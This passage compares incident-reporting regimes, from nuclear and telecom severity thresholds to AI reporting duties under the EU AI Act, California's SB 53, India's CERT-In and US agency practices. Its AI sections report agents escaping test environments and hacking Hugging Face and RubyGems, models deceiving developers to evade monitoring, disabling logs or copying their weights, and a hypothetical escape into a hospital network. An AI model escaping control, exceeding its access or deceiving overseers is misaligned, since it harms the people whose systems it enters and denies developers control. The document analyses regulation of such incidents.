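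A continuous scale also handles revised estimates better. The commission's 630,000 TBq gives a magnitude of 7.1. TEPCO, the plant's operator, later estimated the release in March 2011 at about 500,000 TBq of iodine-131 and 10,000 each of caesium-137 and caesium-134, which is equivalent to 930,000 TBq of iodine-131 and gives 7.3. Smythe preferred a higher estimate that gives 7.5. The magnitude rises by a few tenths as the data improve, which reflects events more accurately than a jump from 5 to 7.

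But the formula needs *R*, which Japan lacked for the first month after the Fukushima accident. Smythe replies that if the data are not available immediately after an accident, people should ask why. At Fukushima, the data were missing in large part because instruments had been lost.

Smythe's scale also cannot rate near misses, and it gives some fatal accidents low scores. At Tokaimura in Japan, in 1999, workers accidentally started a chain reaction in a mixing tank, and two of them died from the radiation. The IAEA rates this as a Level 4 accident. Smythe calculates a magnitude of about 1.6 because very little radioactivity escaped, and the public would take that number to mean that nothing much had happened.

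His own table also has problems. He gives Three Mile Island a magnitude of 7.9, higher than Fukushima, by putting its release at 3.7 million TBq. That is ten times the official figure, which he considers far too low. A larger problem is that he did not convert the gas released, which was almost entirely xenon and other noble gases that the INES multipliers count as zero. By the IAEA's account, the release was far too small for Level 4 and would give a magnitude below 3. For Kyshtym, he uses a million TBq and gets 7.3, whereas the manual's example, with strontium and caesium converted, comes to about 20,500 TBq and a magnitude of 5.6.

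This matters for his claim that the world should expect a catastrophic accident every 12 to 15 years. He bases it on four accidents above magnitude 7 in sixty years. Without Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, there would be two, or one every thirty years, which is the rate he derives from INES.

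## What do telecommunications agreements settle in advance?

By design, an INES rating does not trigger any action. Several telecommunications rules, by contrast, require someone to act once a condition is met, whether or not anyone has graded the event. One of them is the agreement on emergency equipment that Truby includes among his four models. He leaves out the mayday call and the thresholds above which a telephone company must report an outage, although both are used far more often.

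### Relief equipment at the border

A flood or earthquake often knocks out the local telephone network, so relief teams bring their own radios and satellite terminals. Governments normally control such equipment closely. A transmitter needs a licence for its frequency, and some security services see satellite telephones as spying tools. *A Life-Saving Treaty*, a page from the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), describes how these rules often made it extremely difficult to bring in equipment and use it quickly.

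Governments drew up the *Tampere Convention* (1998) to deal with this problem. It defines a disaster as "a serious disruption of the functioning of society" that poses a significant, widespread threat to life, health, property or the environment. The cause can be an accident, nature or human activity, and the disaster can develop suddenly or over years. Because this definition depends on effects, it could cover a disaster caused by an AI system.

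The convention has no severity scale. An event either meets its definition of a disaster or does not, and no official has to declare one. States do not have to report disasters either. The process starts when the state that needs help requests it, and no help may be provided under the convention without that state's consent. The state can accept only part of what is offered, such as satellite terminals but not technicians, and can end the arrangement at any time by written notice. Relief organisations can provide help but cannot request it on a country's behalf.

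The convention names its coordinator in advance, the UN Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads the UN's humanitarian office. A state can send its request for help to another government directly or through the coordinator, who must pass it on immediately to the other appropriate parties. The coordinator also keeps the lists and drafts model agreements, with technical support from the ITU. The job covers only international coordination, and each state keeps the right to direct and supervise the help on its own territory.

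Other provisions deal with questions that would otherwise cost time during the emergency:

- **Contacts and resources.** Each state tells the coordinator which authorities may request, offer, accept and end assistance, and which can identify useful equipment. Listing the equipment itself is optional, so the "inventory" may be little more than a directory. Unlike the 24-hour networks of police and cybersecurity agencies, it does not require anyone to answer at night.
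- **Staff.** Foreign relief workers whom the host has accepted get immunity from arrest and legal process for acts directly related to their work. The host may not tax or seize their equipment. All this applies only "to the extent permitted by its national law".
- **Costs.** A helper that wants its money back must say so in writing before it provides the help, with the amount or a way to calculate it. A state that has not agreed to the terms owes nothing.
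- **Barriers.** The convention lists ways to relax rules on imports, frequencies, licences and the movement of staff. A government can, for example, clear equipment in advance, recognise foreign licences or waive a rule temporarily. It must tell the coordinator what it has done, and the coordinator publishes an up-to-date list.

Reducing barriers is the convention's main purpose, but its provisions for this are weaker than their reputation. States must reduce barriers only "when possible, and in conformity with their national law", and another paragraph preserves their customs and export controls. The Logistics Cluster's *Information and Communication Technology (ICT)*, a field guide for aid workers, says that a member country that has declared an emergency and accepted UN help cannot impede the use of their equipment, but the convention's text does not support this. A team that relied on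 the guide could have its equipment stopped by customs at an airport and find that it had the weaker legal case.

The convention gives governments a list of things to waive and a place to publish the waivers, but each government must still change its own rules before a disaster. If it has not, an arriving relief team gains little from the treaty. Truby's description of these agreements as removing legal barriers is therefore too generous.

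### Who joined, and what happened at customs

The Tampere Convention took effect on 8 January 2005, six and a half years after governments adopted it, whereas the nuclear notification convention took effect one month after adoption. ITU puts the number of ratifications at 49, about a quarter of the UN's members. Its page implies that all 49 came before the treaty took effect, but only thirty were needed. Some countries joined with reservations. Colombia, for instance, does not accept binding settlement of disputes, according to *Tampere Convention*, a briefing from the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, the group of aid agencies responsible for communications.

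It is hard to show that the convention has made a difference in any particular disaster. The ITU sent satellite terminals to Peru, a party to the convention, after the earthquake of August 2007. But it also sent them to Myanmar, which had not joined, after Cyclone Nargis in May 2008. A government that wants this help can receive it without joining the convention.

Myanmar also shows the limits of a system based on consent. Its military government restricted the telephones and radios that relief agencies could bring in while much of the Irrawaddy delta had no working communications. After Nepal's earthquake in 2015, the UN's senior official in the country publicly asked the government to relax customs checks because relief goods of all kinds were piling up at Kathmandu airport. Nepal's government wanted the help but had not settled in advance which checks to drop, a problem that a waiver could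 have solved. A waiver would not have helped in Myanmar, because the government did not want foreigners to have radios.

### Mayday, pan-pan, sécurité

The ITU's Radio Regulations, the binding rules on the use of radio frequencies, contain a much older and more successful arrangement. They set out three kinds of emergency call, each with its own spoken signal. *Mayday* has been the international distress call since 1927.

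| Call | When to use it | Priority | What others must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress: "mayday" | A ship, aircraft, vehicle or person is in grave and imminent danger and needs help immediately | Above all other traffic | Stop any transmission that could interfere, listen, and respond |
| Urgency: "pan-pan" | The caller has a very urgent message about the safety of a ship, aircraft, vehicle or person | Above everything except distress | Leave the channel clear for the message |
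| Safety: "sécurité" | The caller has an important warning about navigation or weather | Above routine traffic | Listen until sure that the message does not concern them |

This is a kind of severity scale, but it ranks events by how soon somebody else must act, which is what the listener needs to know, rather than by the amount of harm. One sailor overboard justifies a mayday. A hurricane that threatens a hundred ships starts as a sécurité message, because those ships still have time to change course.

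The regulations let the person in charge of a ship or aircraft in danger authorise a distress call without approval from its owner, its government or a committee. They also let a vessel in distress use any means it has to attract attention. This works because the caller usually knows most about the danger and, unlike the Soviet government after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, has little to gain by hiding it.

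The duty to respond goes beyond answering by radio. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, the master of a ship that can help must go "with all speed" to people in distress. A master who cannot go, or who judges it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the ship's log.

*Rescue coordination centres* on land organise the search. Under a 1979 treaty on search and rescue at sea, governments divide the oceans into regions and name a centre for each. If an alert reaches the wrong centre, that centre deals with it until the right one takes over, so callers do not need to know whose waters they are in. The centres also have three phases of their own, which can start without a call. If a yacht is overdue, the centre begins with an uncertainty phase and makes enquiries. It moves to an alert phase if these find nothing, and to a distress phase once it is reasonably certain that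 people are in grave danger.

### Most beacon alerts are false

Ships, aircraft and hikers can also carry beacons that send a distress signal by satellite. The satellite system, Cospas-Sarsat, grew out of an agreement between Canada, France, the United States and the Soviet Union, and passes the alerts to rescue centres. By American and international counts, well over 90% of alerts from modern beacons are false. People set beacons off by knocking them out of their brackets, testing them wrongly or throwing them away with the battery still connected.

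Suppose that 95% of alerts are false. Under the warning rule, a search is then worthwhile if the harm it can avoid is more than twenty times the cost of a wasted search. The danger to a crew in cold water easily meets that threshold, but sending a helicopter to nineteen false alerts for every real one would still be expensive and would wear out the rescuers.

Rescue services have mostly dealt with false alerts by reducing the work each one causes. A modern beacon sends a digital code that identifies it, and its owner is supposed to register a telephone number with the authorities. The rescue centre can call the owner or a relative while it prepares the search, and this resolves many false alarms. Older beacons sent an anonymous analogue tone that other equipment could also produce, so the only way to check an alert was to go and look. Satellites stopped monitoring for that tone in February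 2009.

A person who sets off an alert by accident must cancel it, and governments have agreed to act against deliberately false calls. But punishing honest mistakes would be unwise because it might make other skippers hesitate to send an alert. When anyone can raise an alarm, identifying the sender quickly matters more than setting a high threshold for alerts.

### Counting user-minutes

For failures of the network itself, regulators use numerical thresholds set by national or regional law rather than by treaty. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, adopted its current system in 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters*, the attacks of September 2001, which cut telephone service in Lower Manhattan, prompted the FCC to adopt it.

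The FCC wanted one measure for telephone lines, mobile networks and other systems. As the Federal Register (2004) records, it chose the *user-minute*. If *N* is the number of users an outage may affect and *t* its length in minutes, the loss is

*L* = *N* × *t*

A company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and has an *L* of at least 900,000. The 900,000 threshold matches an earlier rule for wireline companies, which covered outages that affected 30,000 customers for 30 minutes (30,000 × 30 = 900,000).

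The current text, in the eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications*, also specifies how to count *N*. For telephone lines, the company counts the working numbers that the outage may affect, whether or not anyone tried to call. When a mobile switch fails, the company multiplies the number of disabled cell sites by its average number of users per site. Both methods are crude, but two engineers with the same records would get the same answer. Annex 2 of the health regulations cannot guarantee that consistency.

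The company must notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering such an outage, send an initial report within 72 hours, and send a final report within 30 days. Companies that carry calls over the internet have longer to make the first notification. If the outage may stop 911 calls, the company must also tell the affected call centre within 30 minutes, by telephone and in writing. The call centre should be told sooner than the regulator, because its staff have to reroute ambulances.

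Reporting early is less risky for a company because the FCC presumes that reports are confidential and the company can withdraw a notification it made by mistake.

The FCC also counts some outages of 30 minutes or more because of what they affect, such as a nuclear power plant, a major military base or an airport's radar. An outage at an airport can qualify because the company's staff know it has been in the news. Losing a single satellite transponder for 30 minutes is also enough, however few people used it.

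The rules also set a response in advance. When the FCC activates its disaster reporting system, mobile companies must open their networks to customers of a rival whose network has failed, where technically feasible, and must have arrangements to help each other. This activation binds companies immediately, unlike the declaration of a PHEIC.

### One outage under two rules

The European Union has combined an outage's duration with the share of users affected. *Technical Guideline on Incident Reporting under the EECC* (Dekker and Vytogianni, 2021), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the method. An outage qualifies for reporting if it exceeds both figures in any row of this table. The last column averages the loss across all the country's users of the service.

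| Lasts more than | Affects more than | Average loss per user at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15% of users | 9 minutes |
| 2 hours | 10% | 12 minutes |
| 4 hours | 5% | 12 minutes |
| 6 hours | 2% | 7 minutes |
| 8 hours | 1% | 5 minutes |

The last column would be constant if only the total mattered. It falls at the end because the guideline gives extra weight to long outages, even when they affect few people. The American formula cannot do this because it simply multiplies the number of people by the duration. It counts 300 villagers without a telephone for 50 hours the same as 30,000 people cut off for half an hour, although each villager is far more likely to need an ambulance during the outage.

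An outage can also qualify in the EU if it causes a loss of at least a million user-hours, provided it lasts an hour or more and affects at least 25,000 connections. This second test mainly matters in large countries, where even 1% of users is a large number of people.

A mobile company might have two million users and 4,000 cell sites in a country with five million mobile users. It would average 500 users per site, so a fault that disabled 600 sites for three hours would affect 600 × 500 = 300,000 people, or 6% of the country's users.

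Under the American rule, the loss is 300,000 users × 180 minutes = 54 million user-minutes, sixty times the threshold. The outage passes the 900,000 threshold after three minutes but does not become reportable until it has lasted thirty. If the staff notice it at once, their first message to the FCC is due within two and a half hours of the fault, while the network is still down.

A three-hour outage that affects 300,000 people, 6% of users, meets neither of the European thresholds. An outage of that length has to affect more than 10% of users or cause a loss of one million user-hours, and this one causes a loss of 900,000 (300,000 × 3). It would meet the second threshold if it lasted another 20 minutes. The guideline also has criteria for the impact on society, so an outage of any size qualifies if it keeps people from reaching the emergency number 112. Other criteria include whether the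 outage happens on an election day or is covered on the evening news.

The European limit of a million user-hours is about 67 times the American one, but they serve different purposes. The American limit determines when a company must alert its regulator. The European thresholds determine which outages a national regulator includes in its yearly summary to ENISA, and each country sets its own, often lower, limits for companies. Numerical thresholds have so far played little part in alerts between countries. The guideline lets regulators decide whether to warn their counterparts abroad about an outage, and it says these messages are for supervision, not crisis management.

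ENISA's reporting tool uses the same user-hours figure to suggest a severity grade. An incident below 100,000 user-hours is "minor", one from 100,000 to a million is "large", and one above a million is "very large". An incident with special significance, such as the loss of emergency calls, is at least "large". The regulator can overrule the suggested grade. The three-hour outage above would be "large".

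On 18 October 2024, NIS2, a broader cybersecurity directive, replaced the telecoms provisions behind the guideline. The European Commission then set EU-wide thresholds for other digital services. A cloud provider, for example, must report when more than 5% of its EU users or more than a million, whichever is fewer, have limited access for over an hour, according to the regulation as Springlex (2024) reproduces it. Sweden's telecoms regulator, PTS, explains in its May 2026 impact assessment, *Konsekvensutredning av Post- och telestyrelsens förslag till föreskrifter*, that the Commission deliberately left telecoms out because countries already had established systems.

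PTS, the Swedish telecoms regulator, proposed new thresholds that would apply from 15 October 2026. They cover outages and also incidents that have not yet done serious damage, such as apparent sabotage that will probably cause a severe disruption. The EU's NIS2 directive calls for covering such incidents, which a threshold based only on hours of lost service would miss.

### What makes the counting possible

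A telephone company knows who its customers are because it bills them, and it knows what normal service looks like, so it can tell when service stops and when it returns. Under the EU regulation for digital services, if nobody noticed when an outage began, its duration is measured from the moment of detection or the first trace in the logs, whichever is earlier. An hour without a telephone is similar enough from one user to the next that adding up the hours makes some sense. A leaked password or a piece of dangerous advice has no such start and end, and nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent unit for AI.

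Even in telecommunications, a company cannot always count the people an incident affects. A network operator that sells capacity to resellers does not know how many customers they have, and Dekker and Vytogianni tell regulators to use estimates in that case. Companies further up the chain have the same difficulty. ECSO's industry paper *NIS2 Implementation Workshop Incident Reporting Voice of Industry* (2024) objects to thresholds based on the customer's side because digital providers often cannot see how many users an incident has affected.

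Numerical thresholds also draw attention to the incidents that are easiest to count. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) lists 188 incidents that European regulators reported to ENISA for that year, more than for any previous year. Of these, 178 were outages and one was a near miss. The reporting form has a category for near misses, but a near miss never meets the numerical thresholds because it involves no lost user-hours.

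The totals also need careful interpretation. Users lost 1,743 million hours in 2024, less than half the 3,906 million lost in 2023, although the number of incidents rose by a fifth. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks may have become more resilient. That is possible, but a few very large failures can dominate a year's total, and the number of reports depends partly on where each country sets its threshold. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency team, has a similar doubt about ENISA's wider incident statistics, because reports from a small country with very low thresholds could far outnumber those from larger countries. It also finds a much higher rate of malicious activity in Austria's voluntary reports than in its mandatory ones.

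The American rules sensibly provide for missing counts of blocked calls, which long-distance carriers count instead of users. A carrier without a live count may estimate from the same day and hour in earlier weeks or, if that fails, from traffic measured after the outage. If it cannot produce a figure by any of these methods, it must report the outage anyway.

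## Which AI incidents must be reported today, and how fast?

A company that loses control of an AI model that then causes a death usually has fifteen days to tell the state of California, whereas an American telephone company has two hours to tell its regulator about a large outage.

AI reporting duties are also much newer. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's duties depend on the incident's severity level. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models, and India's computer emergency team has told organisations to report AI security incidents within six hours.

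### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two reporting duties that share one definition. Article 3(49) defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
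- serious harm to property or the environment.

One of these results must already have happened, so a near miss does not count. The definition includes results caused "indirectly". Infor.pl's *Nie każdy błąd AI można naprawić. Przepisy przewidują poważne incydenty i procedury*, a Polish legal guide, gives the example of an AI output that does damage only when an employee or another system later uses it to make a decision. Even a serious disruption must be "irreversible" to count, so if engineers repair a regional power cut by the evening, a company's lawyers could argue that nothing needs reporting unless somebody was hurt.

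The first duty, in Article 73, falls on providers of *high-risk* systems. These include systems for uses the Act treats as sensitive, such as recruitment or border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, immediately after establishing that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It has at most fifteen days after becoming aware of the incident, ten if someone has died, and two for critical infrastructure or for an infringement that harms people across several member states. The first report may be incomplete, and filing one is not an admission of liability.

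The provider can therefore report before it is sure of the cause, which partly meets Truby's demand that suspected AI involvement should count. But the Act still requires the harm itself to be certain, whereas the Swedish and Soviet officials of 1986 had to make decisions about harm that had not yet happened.

If the benefit of a warning halves every twelve hours, it will have halved thirty times by day fifteen, leaving about a billionth of the original benefit. A fifteen-day deadline is therefore much too long for a regulator that hopes to stop accidents, though it is reasonable for learning from them.

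### What the Omnibus did to Article 73

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators passed it quickly so that new deadlines for high-risk systems would take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Obligations for sensitive uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

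The effect on incident reporting is less obvious. The Omnibus postponed Chapter III, which classifies high-risk systems and sets their requirements, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. The general start date did not move. Abreu Advogados, a Portuguese law firm, still lists 2 August 2026 for all provisions without their own date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date for the reporting duty. On the most natural reading, Article 73 has applied to high-risk systems since August 2026, but no system will legally count as high-risk until December 2027. A provider that reports an incident before then is probably doing so voluntarily.

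Abreu Advogados notes that the Omnibus also requires providers to report directly to the Commission's AI Office, instead of to a national authority, when that office has exclusive competence over a high-risk system.

In September 2025 the European Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting form, with comments due by 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes one system and one event, and that it gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no way to report incidents. Their counterexample to the first point is a cyberattack that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent,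 so there was no single malfunction to report.

Both points seem right, and the second problem is easier to fix. A reporting channel for outsiders would let the authorities rely less on the company's candour, much as WHO can use sources other than governments to learn about outbreaks.

### General-purpose models and the research exemption

The Act's second duty concerns the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the provider must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Omnibus did not postpone this duty, which has applied since August 2025.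 Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 55 prohibits "undue delay" in reporting but sets no limit in days. A company and the Commission could disagree about almost any delay, and neither can know which delays are acceptable until a case comes up. The draft guidance on Article 73 does not clarify this, because the European Commission (2025) expressly excluded Article 55 from it.

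Another gap is that Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Much of the most worrying behaviour in 2026 took place in company tests, including a July case in which agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters presumably never considered whether a test becomes "real-world" if it gets out of the sealed environment it was meant to stay in.

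### Five days for a cyberattack

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets the missing deadlines. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must still comply with Article 55 but has to find another way to show that it does.

The Code sorts initial reports into four tiers, counted from the moment the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

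- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a model copying out its own;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

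The company then updates an unresolved report at least every four weeks and files a final one within sixty days of resolving the incident.

Three of the tiers repeat Article 73's limits. The five-day tier has no counterpart there, since Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. Under the Code, a theft of model weights is reportable within days even if the thief has not yet used them. It is less clear that the Act itself requires this, because a company that had not signed the Code could argue that a break-in is not a serious incident unless it leads to death, serious property damage or another listed result. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face hack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

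The Code also covers near misses, a term that Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds three times in the Code but nowhere in the AI Act. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, reassess their safety framework and update the report on a model. They do not have to report them to the AI Office as incidents, so what they learn from a near miss may reach the regulator late and in summary, or not at all.

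### Fifty people and a billion dollars

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

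Summaries of SB 53 often give the impression that an incident counts only if it kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. In the statute, those figures belong to the definition of *catastrophic risk*. They describe a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will do that much harm in one of a few ways, for example through expert help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. The definition of a critical safety incident is separate and covers four cases:

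1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

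The large figures matter only in the second and fourth cases, since one injured person is enough in the first and third. The fourth requires no harm, which is unusual among the binding rules. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it, and the developer must also conclude that the behaviour made a disaster on the scale of fifty casualties or a billion dollars materially more likely. Engineers who find that a model has disabled a log file can disagree in good faith about whether it did so, as health officials can disagree when they apply Annex 2.

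The list has some odd results. A developer must report if its AI agent escapes its control and one person dies. But if a criminal uses the same model, working as designed, to attack a hospital and one patient dies, none of the four cases clearly applies. EU rules would require the company to report a death through misuse, provided it accepts that its model indirectly led to the death.

SB 53 is more open than the EU's draft guidance about who can report, because the state must also accept reports from the public. It also covers models that a developer uses only internally, and each report must include whether the incident involved internal use. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report. Publicity is probably a greater threat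 to companies of that size than the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments after its signing brought it close to California's law, but its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has added a third state law, SB 315. A developer with users across the country therefore has to meet several deadlines for one event, and in practice the shortest will determine when its lawyers start work.

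### Six hours in India

In November 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, published guidelines on security audits of AI systems. According to the journalist Aashish Aryan, the guidelines state that government bodies and private companies must report all AI-related security incidents to CERT-In within six hours.

The six-hour limit dates from CERT-In's 2022 directions, which applied it to a list of cyber incidents, counting from when an organisation notices an incident or is told about it, according to the legal news service Mondaq. That list already included attacks on AI systems and suspicious activity affecting them, so the new guidelines mainly remove doubt about whether AI incidents are covered. They also sort AI systems into four risk tiers, from low to critical. The tier affects how closely auditors examine a system, but the six-hour limit applies to all four.

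CERT-In's threshold is low because suspicious activity is enough to require a report, so an organisation need not wait for damage. But the rule covers only security incidents. If a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose without anyone having tampered with it, that is a serious incident under the European definition but hardly a security incident. Within six hours, an organisation can also report little more than that something is wrong with the system. That may be enough for a first alert, provided CERT-In has staff to read it and does not expect an explanation.

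### One event, several clocks

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Must harm have occurred? | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident with a likely causal link | Yes | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Yes | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
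| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, though a breach is enough | As for Article 55 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for some deception by a model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to another authority if life is in imminent danger |
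| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| India, CERT-In | Companies and government bodies | AI-related security incident | No | CERT-In | 6 hours |

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer learns that its model, running in a customer's software, has escaped its controls and broken into a hospital's network, and that a patient has died as a result. If the incident falls under Indian jurisdiction, CERT-In should receive a report by 3 p.m. that day. New York's deadline is the morning of 4 March. The Code's deadlines are 6 March for the break-in and 11 March for the death, and California's is 16 March. If the model is still loose and other patients are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority in California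 by the morning of 2 March.

If the hospital had switched to paper in time and nobody had been hurt, India's limit and the Code's five-day limit would stay the same. In California, and probably in New York, the duty to report would disappear unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that points to a catastrophe. Yet other hospitals would have just as much reason to want a warning, because the model did the same thing in both cases.

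### The American agencies' voluntary practices

No US federal law requires reports of this kind. Instead, three federal agencies have issued voluntary advice: NIST, which sets technical standards; CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity; and the National Security Agency (NSA). Their document, published on 16 October 2026, sets out ten practices for companies that train and test highly capable AI agents. The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because the Trump administration does.

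It defines an *SI control incident* as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, according to The National Law Review. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must help define the agent's task or keep humans in charge of the agent. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system, an SI control incident is caused by the AI system itself. The agencies' examples go beyond hacking and include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery.

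An *SI control near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An incident does not require harm, so an agent that breaks out of its test environment has caused one even if it does no damage. If a firewall stopped the agent on the way out, that would be a near miss. None of the binding rules covers near misses, except perhaps India's when the attempt looks like an attack.

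"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at a security company, calls this exclusion a blind spot. The distinction is sensible for research on why agents misbehave, but awkward for reporting, because in the first hours nobody may know whether an agent acted on its own or somebody tricked it. A company that takes the definition literally might investigate before deciding which kind of report to write.

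The practices advise companies to prepare by using severity scoring, running drills, opening a channel through which outsiders can report problems and bringing in independent auditors. After an incident, a company should do the following:

- notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders;
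- meet its legal duties, including any cybersecurity reports it owes to CISA;
- then voluntarily send information on control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why;
- tell the public where appropriate, "as early as feasible" in the words that The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes from its account of the document.

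The first item fills a gap, because the laws in the table require reports to regulators but include little about warning the people whose computers an agent has just entered. American telecoms rules are better here, because they require companies to warn emergency call centres within thirty minutes.

The agencies cannot compel anyone to follow these practices, but the National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark as insurers, customers and courts start to ask whether a company behaved reasonably. NIST is also looking at what AI-specific reporting requires and plans to update its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

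### How many reports, and who passes them on?

Very little is public about how companies use these channels. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reported that the Commission confirmed on 7 September 2026 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but its spokesman would not say when. EFE and others linked the report to a German website that OpenAI's agents had used as a noticeboard. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face hack but not of the German website. OpenAI had also filed nothing about RubyGems, a software registry that its agents had targeted in May, according to independent researchers. Euractiv's account is more specific and probably correct.

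Only one filing under Article 55 is known. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" rather narrowly, a reading that may be legally correct. Hennis thought the filing was about the German website and was puzzled, because nobody had died and no infrastructure had failed.

For comparison, the TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or tests that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. Its author's own tally is over 80. Many of these would not meet any legal definition, and companies may have filed confidential reports, so the gap does not prove that they are breaking the law. The first official figures should come from California, where the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report from 2027 with anonymous, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed.

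The AI Office can request information from a company without waiting for it to come forward. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the Office has sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions into other organisations, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. These requests resemble WHO's requests for verification, but unlike WHO, the Commission can fine a company that answers incorrectly.

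An incident report might not be shared beyond the authority that receives it. Within the EU, Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident. Article 78 allows but does not require the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, and only where a confidentiality arrangement exists. California's statute allows officials to send reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. Neither law includes anything like the nuclear convention's duty to warn any country an accident may affect.

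For now, a foreign government mostly depends on the company involved to tell it about an incident. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, according to the TechRadar article. Even if the company had filed a full report with EU or California authorities on the first day, they would not have been obliged to inform the Australian government.

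## Can AI incidents be graded on one severity scale?

A government that learns of an AI incident abroad still has to judge how serious it is. Nuclear officials can use INES for this. Nobody seems to have published a detailed equivalent for AI, but several narrower schemes exist, and they measure different things.

### Existing schemes

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's terms after a review of more than thirty frameworks, standards and laws. It distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that could plausibly follow.

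| What is at stake | Harm has happened | Harm could plausibly follow |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment | AI incident | AI hazard |
| Death, or serious harm of the kinds above | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
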